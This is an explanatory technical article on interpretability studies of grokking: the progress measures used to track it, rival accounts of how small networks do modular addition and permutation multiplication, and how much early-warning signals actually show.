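To compute restricted loss, one runs the checkpoint on all pairs, transforms the logits, sets $z_{\text{rest}}$ to zero, transforms back and computes the loss. Nanda said on AXRP that he and his coauthors evaluated it on the test data. Restricted loss estimates how well the network would do on unseen sums if it used only the generalising algorithm. It can fall while the ordinary test loss is still high, if the algorithm already works but other components distort the output.

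For excluded loss, one instead sets $z_{\text{key}}$ to zero, keeps the rest and computes the loss on the training data. The comparison has to use training data because a network that had only memorised answers would do badly on unseen sums with or without the key components. On training sums, the ablation should leave such a network almost unaffected, while a network that relies on the Fourier algorithm should start getting the answers wrong. The gap between excluded loss and ordinary training loss therefore indicates how much of the training performance depends on the Fourier algorithm.

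This reading assumes that memorisation is spread thinly across all the components, so that removing 20 out of 12,769 hardly affects it. Nanda conceded in the same interview that memorisation might use the key directions too, though he thought this was probably not a problem in practice. The assumption looks safe early in training, because excluded loss then stays close to training loss, but it is harder to check once both solutions are present.

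Neither ablation can be applied while the network works on a single sum, because both need its outputs for the whole table. Excluded loss therefore depends on the network's outputs for test sums, even though only training sums count towards the loss. Nanda called editing recorded outputs in this way "a kind of weird thing to do" and thought it would be reasonable to object to it. The two losses are suited to analysing small, complete tables, since nobody could list every possible input to a language model.

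### The Gini coefficient

Their third measure does not require the five frequencies. Economists use the Gini coefficient to describe how unequally people share income, and Nanda and colleagues used it to describe how unequally a weight matrix distributes its size over the Fourier components. For $n$ components with sizes $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n \sum_i x_i}.$$

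The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly size is spread across components, so it rises as a matrix becomes concentrated in a few frequencies. It is 0 when four components are equal in size and 0.75 when one of the four has all the size. With more components, this maximum approaches 1. If five of 56 frequencies were equally strong and the rest absent, the coefficient would be 0.91. Nanda and colleagues computed it for the embedding and for the combined matrix that maps MLP neurons to logits.

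The Gini coefficient is not a dependable sign of generalisation under other training methods. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, instead of weight decay. Several of these reached test accuracies above 99.95 per cent, but their embeddings had Gini coefficients of only 0.20 to 0.26, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for networks trained with weight decay on 40 to 90 per cent of the addition table. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the dropout networks had not trained for long enough and that dropout forces a network to spread its computation over redundant parts.

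### Three phases of training

Plotted over the main run, the measures divide training into three phases, after which the network is stable.

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | High and flat | Falls suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Falls further |
| Excluded loss | Falls with training loss | Rises | Levels off |
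| Gini coefficient | Roughly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

During memorisation, removing the key frequencies makes little difference, so the network must be getting its training answers right by other means. From epoch 1,400 the training loss is flat, but excluded loss climbs for the next 8,000 epochs. The network still gets the training sums right but depends more and more on the Fourier algorithm to do so, a change that the ordinary loss curves don't show. The sum of its squared weights shrinks steadily over the same period, then much faster in the cleanup phase, as the network loses what remains of the memorised solution.

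Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay. A memorising solution needs more weight for each additional example, while the general algorithm needs the same amount for any number of examples. With enough examples, the general algorithm can reach a given training loss with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it.

Several of their experiments support this account. Networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (any method that discourages needlessly complex solutions). In the run they plotted without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the Fourier circuit never began to form. Weaker weight decay made grokking slower. As expected, the amount of data also mattered. Networks trained on at least 60 per cent of the table generalised immediately, while those trained on 10 or 20 per cent had still not generalised after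 40,000 epochs. For a modulus of 53, which leaves far fewer sums to memorise, the networks grokked only when Nanda and colleagues raised the weight decay from 1 to 5.

But smaller weights cannot be the whole explanation, because an alternative penalty on the absolute values of the weights never produced grokking. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this penalty pushes a network to use few neurons, whereas the Fourier algorithm uses many.

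### Why test accuracy jumps only in cleanup

Test accuracy doesn't rise gradually as the circuit forms between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, because the memorised solution adds noise to the network's outputs on sums outside the training set. Nanda pointed out on AXRP that the network does significantly worse than random guessing on the test data at this stage. Training never rewards low confidence on unfamiliar sums, so the network assigns high probability to wrong answers.

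An example with invented numbers shows how this can delay the jump. Suppose that for an unseen sum the Fourier circuit gives the right answer a lead of 6 over every other candidate, while noise from the memorised solution adds 10 to the logit of one wrong candidate. The network then picks the wrong candidate by a margin of 4. If the lead grows to 8 and the noise falls to 9, both have improved but the network is still wrong. If the noise then falls to 7 while the lead stays at 8, the right answer wins. Noise from the single memorised solution shrinks for all sums at once, so many test answers can become correct within a short time.

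*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which applies similar methods to a wider class of algebraic operations, also places grokking at the critical point after which the general algorithm can compete with the memorised one.

Restricted loss directly tests this explanation because computing it artificially removes the supposed noise. If noise is masking a working circuit, removing it should improve the network's answers before cleanup begins. Nanda and colleagues found that restricting the main network to its key frequencies did improve its accuracy during training, before the network removed the noise itself.

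Circuit formation and cleanup overlap somewhat. Restricted loss continues to fall during cleanup, and its curve bends at about the time grokking begins. If the circuit had been complete by epoch 9,400 and only noise remained, restricted loss should have changed little after that. Nanda acknowledged on the podcast that the distinction between the two phases is "not perfectly pure". He was also unsure whether the network has separate weights for memorising and generalising, or gradually converts the same weights from one to the other. It is safer to say that much of the circuit exists before the jump, and that it improves further during the jump while the noise disappears.

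### Frequencies and steps

The measures separate some parts of the circuit better than others, and frequencies are fairly easy to tell apart. In the finished network, 44 neurons belong to frequency 14, and the weights from these neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of a sine and a cosine of that frequency. Nanda and colleagues also computed excluded loss for each key frequency on its own, and tracked how strongly each of the five waves appeared in the logits during training. These curves can show whether frequency 14 became important before frequency 52. The separation is incomplete because two of the attention heads carry all five frequencies.

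The steps of the algorithm are harder to distinguish. Both losses are computed from the logits, which depend on the embedding, the multiplication and the final weighted sums. Restricted loss can't fall far until every step works reasonably well, so it doesn't show which step developed last, just as the product of the matching and copying scores didn't in the earlier example. The Gini coefficient is measured separately for the embedding and the output weights, but both values rise sharply in the same phase, and it doesn't measure the multiplication step between them.

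### The objection from hindsight

Nanda and colleagues chose the frequencies for restricted and excluded loss by applying a Fourier transform to the output weights of the finished network and taking the frequencies that stood out. The restricted loss at epoch 3,000 therefore uses information from the end of training, so nobody could have calculated it when the network was at that epoch.

The choice of frequencies matters because it varies between runs. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks, changing only the random seed. One used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. If a researcher had monitored the first of these two runs with the five frequencies found in the main network, the restricted loss would presumably have stayed high even as the network generalised, because it never came to use those frequencies.

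Choosing the frequencies after training may also make training look more orderly than it was, because restricted loss tracks only the frequencies in the final algorithm and leaves out any that grew and then faded. In the main network, the embedding still contained a sixth frequency at the end of training that later parts of the network did not appear to use significantly. Restricted loss alone cannot show how many frequencies developed without becoming part of the final algorithm.

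Nanda and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this part of the problem by computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest value. They report that the resulting plots were broadly similar. A researcher could compute this variant during a run, without waiting to see which frequencies the network ends up using. The Gini coefficient has the same advantage, but it rises sharply only in cleanup, when the test loss is already falling.

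Even these versions depend on knowing that the network will add using waves, which researchers learned by studying trained networks. Nanda recalled on AXRP that he stared at the weights for a week and a half before he understood the algorithm, then spent another week or two refining his account. The paper lists the amount of manual work as a limitation. Another is that the measures apply only to small networks on one particular task, which a single circuit can solve. Larger models use many circuits on harder problems, and Nanda and colleagues think that progress on these models will require automated analysis or measures that do not depend on the task.

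As they concede, the measures also cannot predict when the transition will happen. In all five runs memorisation was complete by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between runs. A researcher could tell from a rising excluded loss that a network had started to rely on the Fourier algorithm, but not how high the loss had to climb before test performance improved. Researchers have to test separately how much warning such a signal gives.

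Hindsight does not invalidate the account of the main run, because the ablations on intermediate checkpoints are real measurements of those checkpoints, but it does limit the use of the measures for forecasting. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signals is retrospective in this sense, and argue that researchers should not consider such signals reliable until they have tested them on outcomes they do not yet know. They add that no study has shown that quantitative findings about grokking carry over directly to the training of large language models, which differs in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data.

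Forecasting a new run with these measures also works only if the new network uses the same algorithm as the old one. Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that their own networks did, but later researchers found networks that solve modular addition in other ways.

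## When two algorithms fit the same network

A progress measure derived from a description of an algorithm inherits any mistake in that description. If researchers keep the right parts of the output but misunderstand how the network produces them, restricted loss falls just as it would if they understood it correctly. Researchers have disagreed in this way about how networks combine group elements and how they do modular addition itself.

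### Permutations as matrices

A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects (permutations) also form a group, called $S_5$, where combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order in which they are combined can change the result.

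A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. With three objects, the permutation that swaps the first two can have the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by itself gives the identity matrix because swapping twice changes nothing. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the number of objects that stay in place. It is one for this swap, three for the identity and zero for a permutation that moves all three objects.

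Some representations split into smaller ones. These 3×3 matrices all leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so removing that direction gives 2×2 matrices with traces lower by 1. For five objects, the same step gives 4×4 matrices, which form the "standard" representation of $S_5$. The "sign" representation assigns each permutation a single number, +1 if an even number of swaps produces it and −1 if an odd number does.

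In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on 40 per cent of the multiplication table of $S_5$. They concluded that it works in three steps:

1. The embeddings convert the inputs into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The neurons multiply these matrices to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. For each candidate $c$, the output weights compute the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$.

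The trace is highest when $c = ab$, because the product is then the identity matrix. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the procedure reduces to the Fourier algorithm.

The main network used the standard and sign representations. Their traces together explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the logits. Using only these two components lowered the test loss by 70 per cent, while deleting them raised the loss to 7.60, above the 4.79 expected from random guessing. Chughtai and colleagues computed restricted and excluded loss as in modular addition, but replaced the key frequencies with the components that the algorithm predicts for these two representations. The curves showed the same three phases, and restricted loss began to fall before the network grokked.

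The multiplication was the least certain step. Each neuron adds a number that depends on $a$ to one that depends on $b$ and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This is not a natural way to multiply matrices. In the neurons devoted to the standard representation, $\rho(ab)$ accounted for only 11.3 per cent of the variation in activity. The separate terms $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ accounted for about 77 per cent, and the remaining 12 per cent came from none of the three. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that this remainder was a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU.

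### The coset account

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, and found that before the ReLU, almost every neuron received only a few distinct values, which matched cosets.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 permutations of five objects that keep the object in place 1 fixed. Its cosets divide the group into blocks of equal size. For this subgroup, one such division sorts the permutations into five blocks by the starting place of the object that ends up in place 1.

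One of their example neurons detects whether a product moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Suppose $b$ acts first and moves that object to place $j$, and $a$ then fills place 1 with whatever is in place $k$. The neuron receives $6 - 2k$ from $a$ and $2j - 6$ from $b$, which add up to $2(j-k)$. The total is zero exactly when $j = k$, which is when the object from place 5 ends up in place 1. If $j$ is 4 and $k$ is 2, the total is 4, and the active neuron is evidence against every candidate that makes this move. If $j$ is 2 and $k$ is 4, the total is −4 and the ReLU returns zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to cover that case. Neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and final place can together identify any of the 120 permutations without multiplying matrices.

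To check that coset neurons do the work, Stander and colleagues removed every neuron whose values were not concentrated on cosets. Accuracy did not change in 126 of the 128 networks, and fell only to 99 and 98 per cent in the other two. They also altered the networks in ways for which the coset account makes definite predictions:

| Change to the network | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
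| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to the neurons | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100%, with a lower loss |

The last result best distinguishes the two accounts. With the absolute value, a single neuron responds to both $j > k$ and $j < k$, so the coset account predicts an improvement, while the matrix account gives no reason to expect one.

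Stander and colleagues thought most of the earlier evidence fit both accounts. Deleting the weights for the key representations, for example, would break the network under either one. They could not find matrices in the embeddings or matrix multiplication in the neurons, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are just the numbers +1 and −1. They reproduced the correlation between logits and traces, but explained it as a by-product of counting the cosets that contain both the right answer and the candidate.

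For the simplest cosets, the two explanations give the same numbers. The right answer and a candidate share one coset for every object that they send to the same place. This count is also the trace of the 5×5 permutation matrix for $abc^{-1}$, and the trace in the standard representation is lower by 1:

| How the candidate differs from the right answer | Shared cosets | Trace in the standard representation |
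|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 | 4 |
| Two objects exchanged | 3 | 2 |
| Three objects rotated | 2 | 1 |
| Two pairs exchanged | 1 | 0 |
| Every object in a different place | 0 | −1 |

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A network that counts these cosets would therefore have the same restricted loss as one that multiplies matrices, at every checkpoint where their counts and traces had equal weight in the output.

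The coset account suggests its own progress measure, the ratio of the variation in a neuron's input within cosets to its total variation. In the run that Stander and colleagues plotted, the median ratio dropped rapidly from about 1 to almost 0 as the loss on unseen inputs approached its final low value. Rival descriptions can therefore each produce a measure that changes around the time of grokking. The ratio does carry extra information, because matrix multiplication would not require the neurons' inputs to cluster by coset.

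### Testing the accounts with proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both earlier accounts had described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. The example neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtracts one place's value from another's. In the networks Wu and colleagues could explain, all the neurons in a circuit share one such list of values, and every combination of starting and final place has a neuron.

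The output weights of the example neuron then lower the score of every candidate that moves the object from place 5 to place 1, and raise the score of all other candidates by a quarter as much. The active neurons only raise the score of the correct answer, because the neurons that would lower it are inactive. The five places correspond to five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and the matrices of the standard representation move these points onto one another. The weights therefore contain the representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, but the network never multiplies two of these matrices together.

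This account also explains why the networks learn some representations more often than others. $S_5$ has another four-dimensional representation, which combines the standard one with the sign, and Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that networks learned it less often. Wu and colleagues point out that its smallest set of points has ten members, compared with five for the standard representation, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

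They tested the descriptions by trying to turn them into proofs about the network's accuracy. A program uses the description to build an idealised network and computes how far the right answer's logit is above the next highest. It then bounds how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is 5 and the difference can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right on that input. A description that leaves out something important gives loose bounds, so the accuracy it can guarantee is low.

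The coset description gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0 per cent for all 100 networks trained on $S_5$. The new description gave a guaranteed minimum of 50.4 per cent on average; it was near 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 for most of the rest. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. Many of the failures had an identifiable cause, such as neurons that did not share one list of values.

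A guarantee of 0 per cent does not refute the coset account, since Wu and colleagues had to decide how to translate it into a proof and may have been too pessimistic. They raise a more serious problem with the interventions, which gave results in the same direction when repeated on a network that the coset account could not fit. Passing the interventions therefore supports the account only weakly, although failing them could have refuted it. All 100 networks, including the roughly half that no description fully explains, also had neurons concentrated both on single representations and on cosets.

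### The clock and the pizza

The second disagreement concerns the Fourier algorithm for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call it the clock because it adds angles the way hours add on a clock. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found that some used another method, which they called the pizza. In both methods, the embeddings place the numbers on circles.

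A twelve-hour clock face can illustrate the pizza algorithm. The algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the face, rather than turning a hand through both angles. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 0 and 4 lies in the same direction but nearer the centre, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint.

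The coordinates of the midpoint, for a frequency with angle $w$, are

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\left(\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big),\ \sin\!\Big(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)\right).$$

The second factor contains half the angle of the sum. The network can roughly double this angle with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The resulting logits differ from the clock's by one factor:

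$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \Big|\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one may not be opposite on another.

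Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers in detail. Model A weighted all positions equally, so its attention could not multiply the inputs. Model B had ordinary attention. The first test compared the gradients of a logit with respect to the two input embeddings. These gradients are identical if the network only adds the embeddings, but generally differ if it multiplies them. The second test, "distance irrelevance", measured how little the right answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs. The third test reduced the embeddings to their three main circles.

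| Test | Model A (pizza) | Model B (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two slopes (1 if identical) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance (low if the difference matters) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With a single circle, Model A's accuracy was 32.8 per cent and fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs. Other networks mixed equal and ordinary attention. Those with more ordinary attention tended to use the clock algorithm rather than the pizza, and wider networks needed more of it to favour the clock.

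Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, compared with about 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left analysing their algorithms to future work.

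### One family or two

Circular embeddings cannot show which algorithm a network uses. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists circular embeddings and output weights as a pattern found in many studies of modular addition, including both Nanda's and Zhong's. The Gini coefficient of the embedding would presumably rise with either algorithm.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that clock and pizza networks implement the same abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify an unknown number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 is 14. In a network, each frequency likewise narrows the answer to a set of regularly spaced candidates, and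 several frequencies together leave only one. In Zhong's pizza network, neurons of frequency 15 that responded strongly to one number also responded to numbers 4 away from it, because 59/15 is about 3.9. The researchers found the same pattern in a clock network, despite differences at a lower level.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), a group that includes several of the same authors, go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They claim that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They grouped all the neurons of one frequency and examined the values entering them. In both a pizza network and a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, two directions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in these values, which formed the disc expected from the pizza algorithm. They also trained hundreds of new networks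 and found that, with either equal or ordinary attention, neurons usually responded most strongly when the two input numbers were close together.

The argument uses a simple model in which each neuron is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, with the same frequency but possibly different starting points (phases). If the two phases match in every neuron, the group's inputs form a disc. If the phases vary independently, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring. The torus appeared in networks that received the two embeddings side by side. The clock's circle can't arise from these sums because it requires products of the waves.

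This makes it likely that networks with ordinary attention have more in common with the pizza than Zhong and colleagues thought. It does not show that the two methods are identical, because the disc describes what enters the neurons, and the two models' logits clearly differed in Zhong's second test. Explaining 99 per cent of the variation also does not mean explaining 99 per cent of the computation. In the $S_5$ network, for example, the component for $\rho(ab)$ made up only 11.3 per cent of the variation, but it was the only component of the neurons' activity that the output needed. The new networks were also trained on 90 per cent of the addition table, whereas Nanda and colleagues produced grokking with 30 per cent. Calling the clock and the pizza one family is reasonable if the family covers any method that combines waves of several frequencies. It is still not known whether ordinary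 attention ever produces a true clock.

### What restricted loss would show

If a network uses the pizza, restricted loss converts its output into that of a clock. The extra factor is itself a sum of waves. With $x = w(a-b)$,

$$\Big|\cos\frac{x}{2}\Big| = \frac{2}{\pi} + \frac{4}{3\pi}\cos x - \frac{4}{15\pi}\cos 2x + \dots$$

Multiplying this by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ gives

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\cos(w(a+b-c)) + \frac{2}{3\pi}\big[\cos(w(2a-c)) + \cos(w(2b-c))\big] - \dots$$

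The first term is the clock's output scaled to 64 per cent. The terms in brackets are waves in $a$ alone or $b$ alone, and the later terms combine different frequencies of $a$ and $b$. Restricted loss keeps only products in which both waves have the same key frequency, so only the clock term remains. In the ideal case, that term accounts for $8/\pi^2$, or 81 per cent, of the variation in the pizza's logits. Zhong and colleagues found that the clock formula explained about 75 per cent of the variation in Model A's logits, while the pizza formula explained 99 per cent.

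Restricted loss would therefore fall as a pizza formed. It might even fall below the ordinary loss, because the restriction also removes the pizza's weakness. For two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, the right answer's score would rise from 0 to 0.64. A researcher who expected a clock could easily think the loss was lower because the restriction had removed leftover memorisation, when it had removed part of the algorithm. Excluded loss would rise, because without the clock term the right answer for such a pair would score −0.64, the lowest of all the candidates at that frequency.

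A good fit to a network's output is weak evidence about how the network computes it. Suppose a perfect lookup table gives the right answer a logit of 10 and every other answer 0. Its output depends only on $a+b-c$, so it is a constant plus a sum of the waves $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over all 56 frequencies, just as the spike in the earlier example needed a wave at every frequency. Keeping all of these waves would leave the table's performance unchanged, even though the table does no trigonometry. Nanda and colleagues' result is informative because five frequencies were enough. This rules out a lookup table of this kind, but it doesn't show how the network combines the waves.

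Test accuracy can be ambiguous in the same way as ablated losses. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) mathematically solves a model in which test accuracy depends only on the weight of one useful feature divided by the overall size of the weights on useless ones. Accuracy rises from 84 to 98 per cent when this ratio goes from 1 to 2, whether the useful weight doubles or the overall size of the useless weights halves.

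Restricted loss can still separate accounts that assign the useful output to different components. If it stayed high in a network that had generalised, the network would have to be using other frequencies or another method. To distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, researchers could instead compute distance irrelevance and the similarity of the two slopes at every checkpoint. For permutations, they could replace the ReLU with the absolute value at each checkpoint and see when the loss starts to improve. An improvement would count against matrix multiplication, but given Wu and colleagues' results, it would not confirm the coset account.

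## What an early signal proves

Papers on progress measures often report a lead time, the number of training steps by which a measure changes before test performance does. A long lead does not prove that the measure has detected the circuit responsible for the later improvement, because many things in a network change before it generalises and the measure may be tracking any of them. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, object that existing measures describe properties of the weights in the region that weight decay favours, without proving that a network needs those properties to reach it.

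Two preprints from 2026 bear on this inference. In June, Sivasankar's *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization* used a signal's long lead over generalization as part of a causal argument. Sivasankar then rewrote the paper with better controls and withdrew the claim. Lin and Wang's *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* studied a task on which established measures gave almost no warning, although an intervention showed that training had changed thousands of epochs earlier.

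### One profile in three orders

Sivasankar's measure tracks agreement between neurons. For each neuron in the first MLP of a two-layer transformer, one averages its activity over all the inputs that have the same answer. This gives a profile with one value per possible answer, and a Fourier transform finds the tallest wave in it. If $m$ is the share of neurons whose tallest wave has the most popular frequency, and $c$ is the share each frequency would have if the neurons were spread evenly, the score is

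$$\frac{m-c}{1-c}.$$

With 48 possible frequencies, $c$ is 1/48. The score is about 0.49 if half of the neurons share a frequency and 1 if all of them do. The measure doesn't require knowing in advance which frequency the network will use, so it avoids part of the objection from hindsight.

The order of the answers matters, because the same values can form a clean wave in one order and a jumble in another. Numerical order works for addition, but multiplication modulo a prime needs the order given by the discrete logarithm. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent of 3 that produces it, so the logarithm of 2 is 2 and that of 6 is 3. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms. For example, 2 × 6 is 5 modulo 7, and the logarithm of 5 is 5. In this order, multiplication becomes addition, so waves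 suit it too.

Suppose that one neuron is active for the answers 1 and 6, a second for 3 and 4, and a third for 2 and 5. In logarithmic order (1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5), each is active at every third position, so all three profiles are waves with two cycles. In numerical order, the largest wave has one cycle for the first two neurons and two cycles for the third, so the profiles only partly match even though the neurons haven't changed.

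Sivasankar trained 60 networks on modular multiplication, 20 for each of the moduli 59, 97 and 113, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. He read the same profiles in logarithmic order, in numerical order and in random orders, and counted a score of 0.50 as synchronised. The logarithmic reading reached 0.50 before both of the others in all 60 networks. When the score also had to stay above the threshold for 500 steps, the logarithmic reading came first in 59. The comparison is well designed because all three readings use the same network, activations and formula. The moment of memorisation is also the same, so it can't explain why one reading came first.

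The fixed threshold of 0.50 favours the logarithmic order, as Sivasankar points out. For modulus 97, 95 per cent of untrained networks scored below about 0.24 in logarithmic order and below about 0.05 in numerical order. From those levels, the logarithmic score has to rise by 0.26 to reach the threshold and the numerical score by 0.45. Even a layer perfectly organised around a single frequency would score only about 0.35 to 0.40 in the wrong orders, so scores in those orders presumably can't reach 0.50 until the neurons share more than a frequency.

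To check whether this produced the result, Sivasankar set each reading's threshold at its untrained level plus the same rise. For rises between 0.10 and 0.35, the logarithmic reading still came first in at least 16 of the 20 networks for every modulus. The smallest rise is the most informative because it keeps the wrong orders well below their ceiling. With thresholds of 0.34 and 0.15 for modulus 97, the logarithmic reading came before the numerical one in at least 19 of 20 networks and never after it. So the right order does show the structure earlier, but how much earlier depends partly on the threshold.

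The same comparison gave similar results on five of six small groups, though less consistently on one of the five. On the sixth, the symmetries of a 16-sided polygon, the advantage over random orders disappeared once every reading had to rise by the same amount. About half of the structure in those networks was in components that the measure does not count.

A signal can appear late because the analysis groups the network's activity by the wrong quantity. In the first version of the paper, the measure lagged grokking by 10,000 steps on multiplication, and Sivasankar concluded that early synchronisation was specific to addition. That analysis had averaged the neurons' activity over inputs with the same sum, although the answer to a multiplication depends on their product.

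### What the lead was worth

In the corrected multiplication runs, lasting synchronisation preceded grokking by an average of 1,960 steps for modulus 59, 1,237 for 97 and 405 for 113, but Sivasankar considers a lead weak evidence on its own. Across the multiplication tasks and the groups, 179 of the 180 networks grokked, all after memorising their training data. In every task, memorisation preceded grokking by more steps on average than synchronisation did. If a lead were enough, training accuracy would be a better detector of the generalising circuit than the synchronisation measure designed to detect it.

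We might expect a measure that follows the cause of grokking to rise earlier in networks that grok earlier. Sivasankar ranked the networks within each task by when they synchronised and by when they grokked, and found a correlation of only 0.18 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. Using the signal time could even make a forecast worse. For modulus 113, the standard deviation between seeds was 289 steps for the grokking step and 1,124 steps for the gap between synchronisation and grokking. Always predicting the average grokking step would therefore have been more accurate than waiting for the signal and adding the average gap.

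One possible reason is that the delay depends on how quickly weight decay removes the memorised solution, which agreement between neurons doesn't reveal. Another is that the measure covers only a minor part of the network. In one addition network from the earlier work, removing the layer that Sivasankar measures lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88. The synchronised neurons may accompany the main computation without performing it. That ablation has not been repeated on multiplication networks, so we don't know whether the same is true of them.

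### The claims that Sivasankar withdrew

Sivasankar originally claimed that synchronisation helped to cause grokking, and that the circuit was already "computation-complete" thousands of steps before the network generalised. The main evidence was an experiment on one network learning addition modulo 97. Sivasankar took the checkpoint at step 1,000, when the neurons had largely synchronised, and continued training with different amounts of weight decay:

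| Weight decay | Step at which the network grokked | Delay after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The experiment changed only the weight decay, not when the neurons synchronised, so it couldn't show that synchronisation mattered. The delay is exactly 3,000 divided by the weight decay. This could mean that the circuit was already finished and the delay was the time the memorised solution took to shrink, but stronger weight decay could equally have sped up the completion of an unfinished circuit. Sivasankar withdrew the causal claim for this reason, and the rewritten paper doesn't make one.

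The claim to have the earliest available predictor was also dropped, because memorisation comes earlier and synchronisation predicts the time of grokking poorly. The original significance test was dropped too. It shuffled the frequencies among the neurons 1,000 times to see what score would arise by chance, but the score depends only on how many neurons have each frequency, which shuffling doesn't change. Every shuffle therefore gave the same score, apart from rounding errors.

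The first version also reported that the measure rose before a form of restricted loss in all nine addition runs. The rewritten paper drops this comparison, which Sivasankar has not re-examined with the new controls. A reader had also found inconsistent numbers in some of the older analyses. The comparison should no longer count as evidence that synchronisation is the earlier signal.

### A plateau on which the usual measures stay flat

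Lin and Wang found a task on which restricted loss barely leads. In parity matching, a network must decide whether two whole numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity, meaning both are even or both are odd. The correct answers form a checkerboard on a 48-by-48 grid. The restricted loss keeps the checkerboard component and the overall average of the network's output, and the excluded loss removes the checkerboard component. Both measures can be defined from the task alone, without first studying a trained network.

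In the four runs examined, the restricted loss stayed near the level of guessing for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. Measurements were taken every 25 epochs at that stage, so the lead was about two readings. The excluded loss rose only around the time of generalisation.

Two measures similar to those of Barak and colleagues gave no earlier warning. The distance of the weights from their initial values levelled off early in training, and the checkerboard pattern in the last hidden layer stayed near zero until the network was about to generalise. The distance measure was not quite the same as the one Barak and colleagues used, because it covered the whole network and theirs was the largest change in any single weight.

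A subcircuit for an earlier step of the mechanism could in principle have grown throughout the plateau while these curves for the combined answer stayed flat. To compare two parities, a network could first work out the parity of each number separately. Those separate patterns are different Fourier components from the checkerboard, and the measures that Lin and Wang plotted for the four runs would not detect them.

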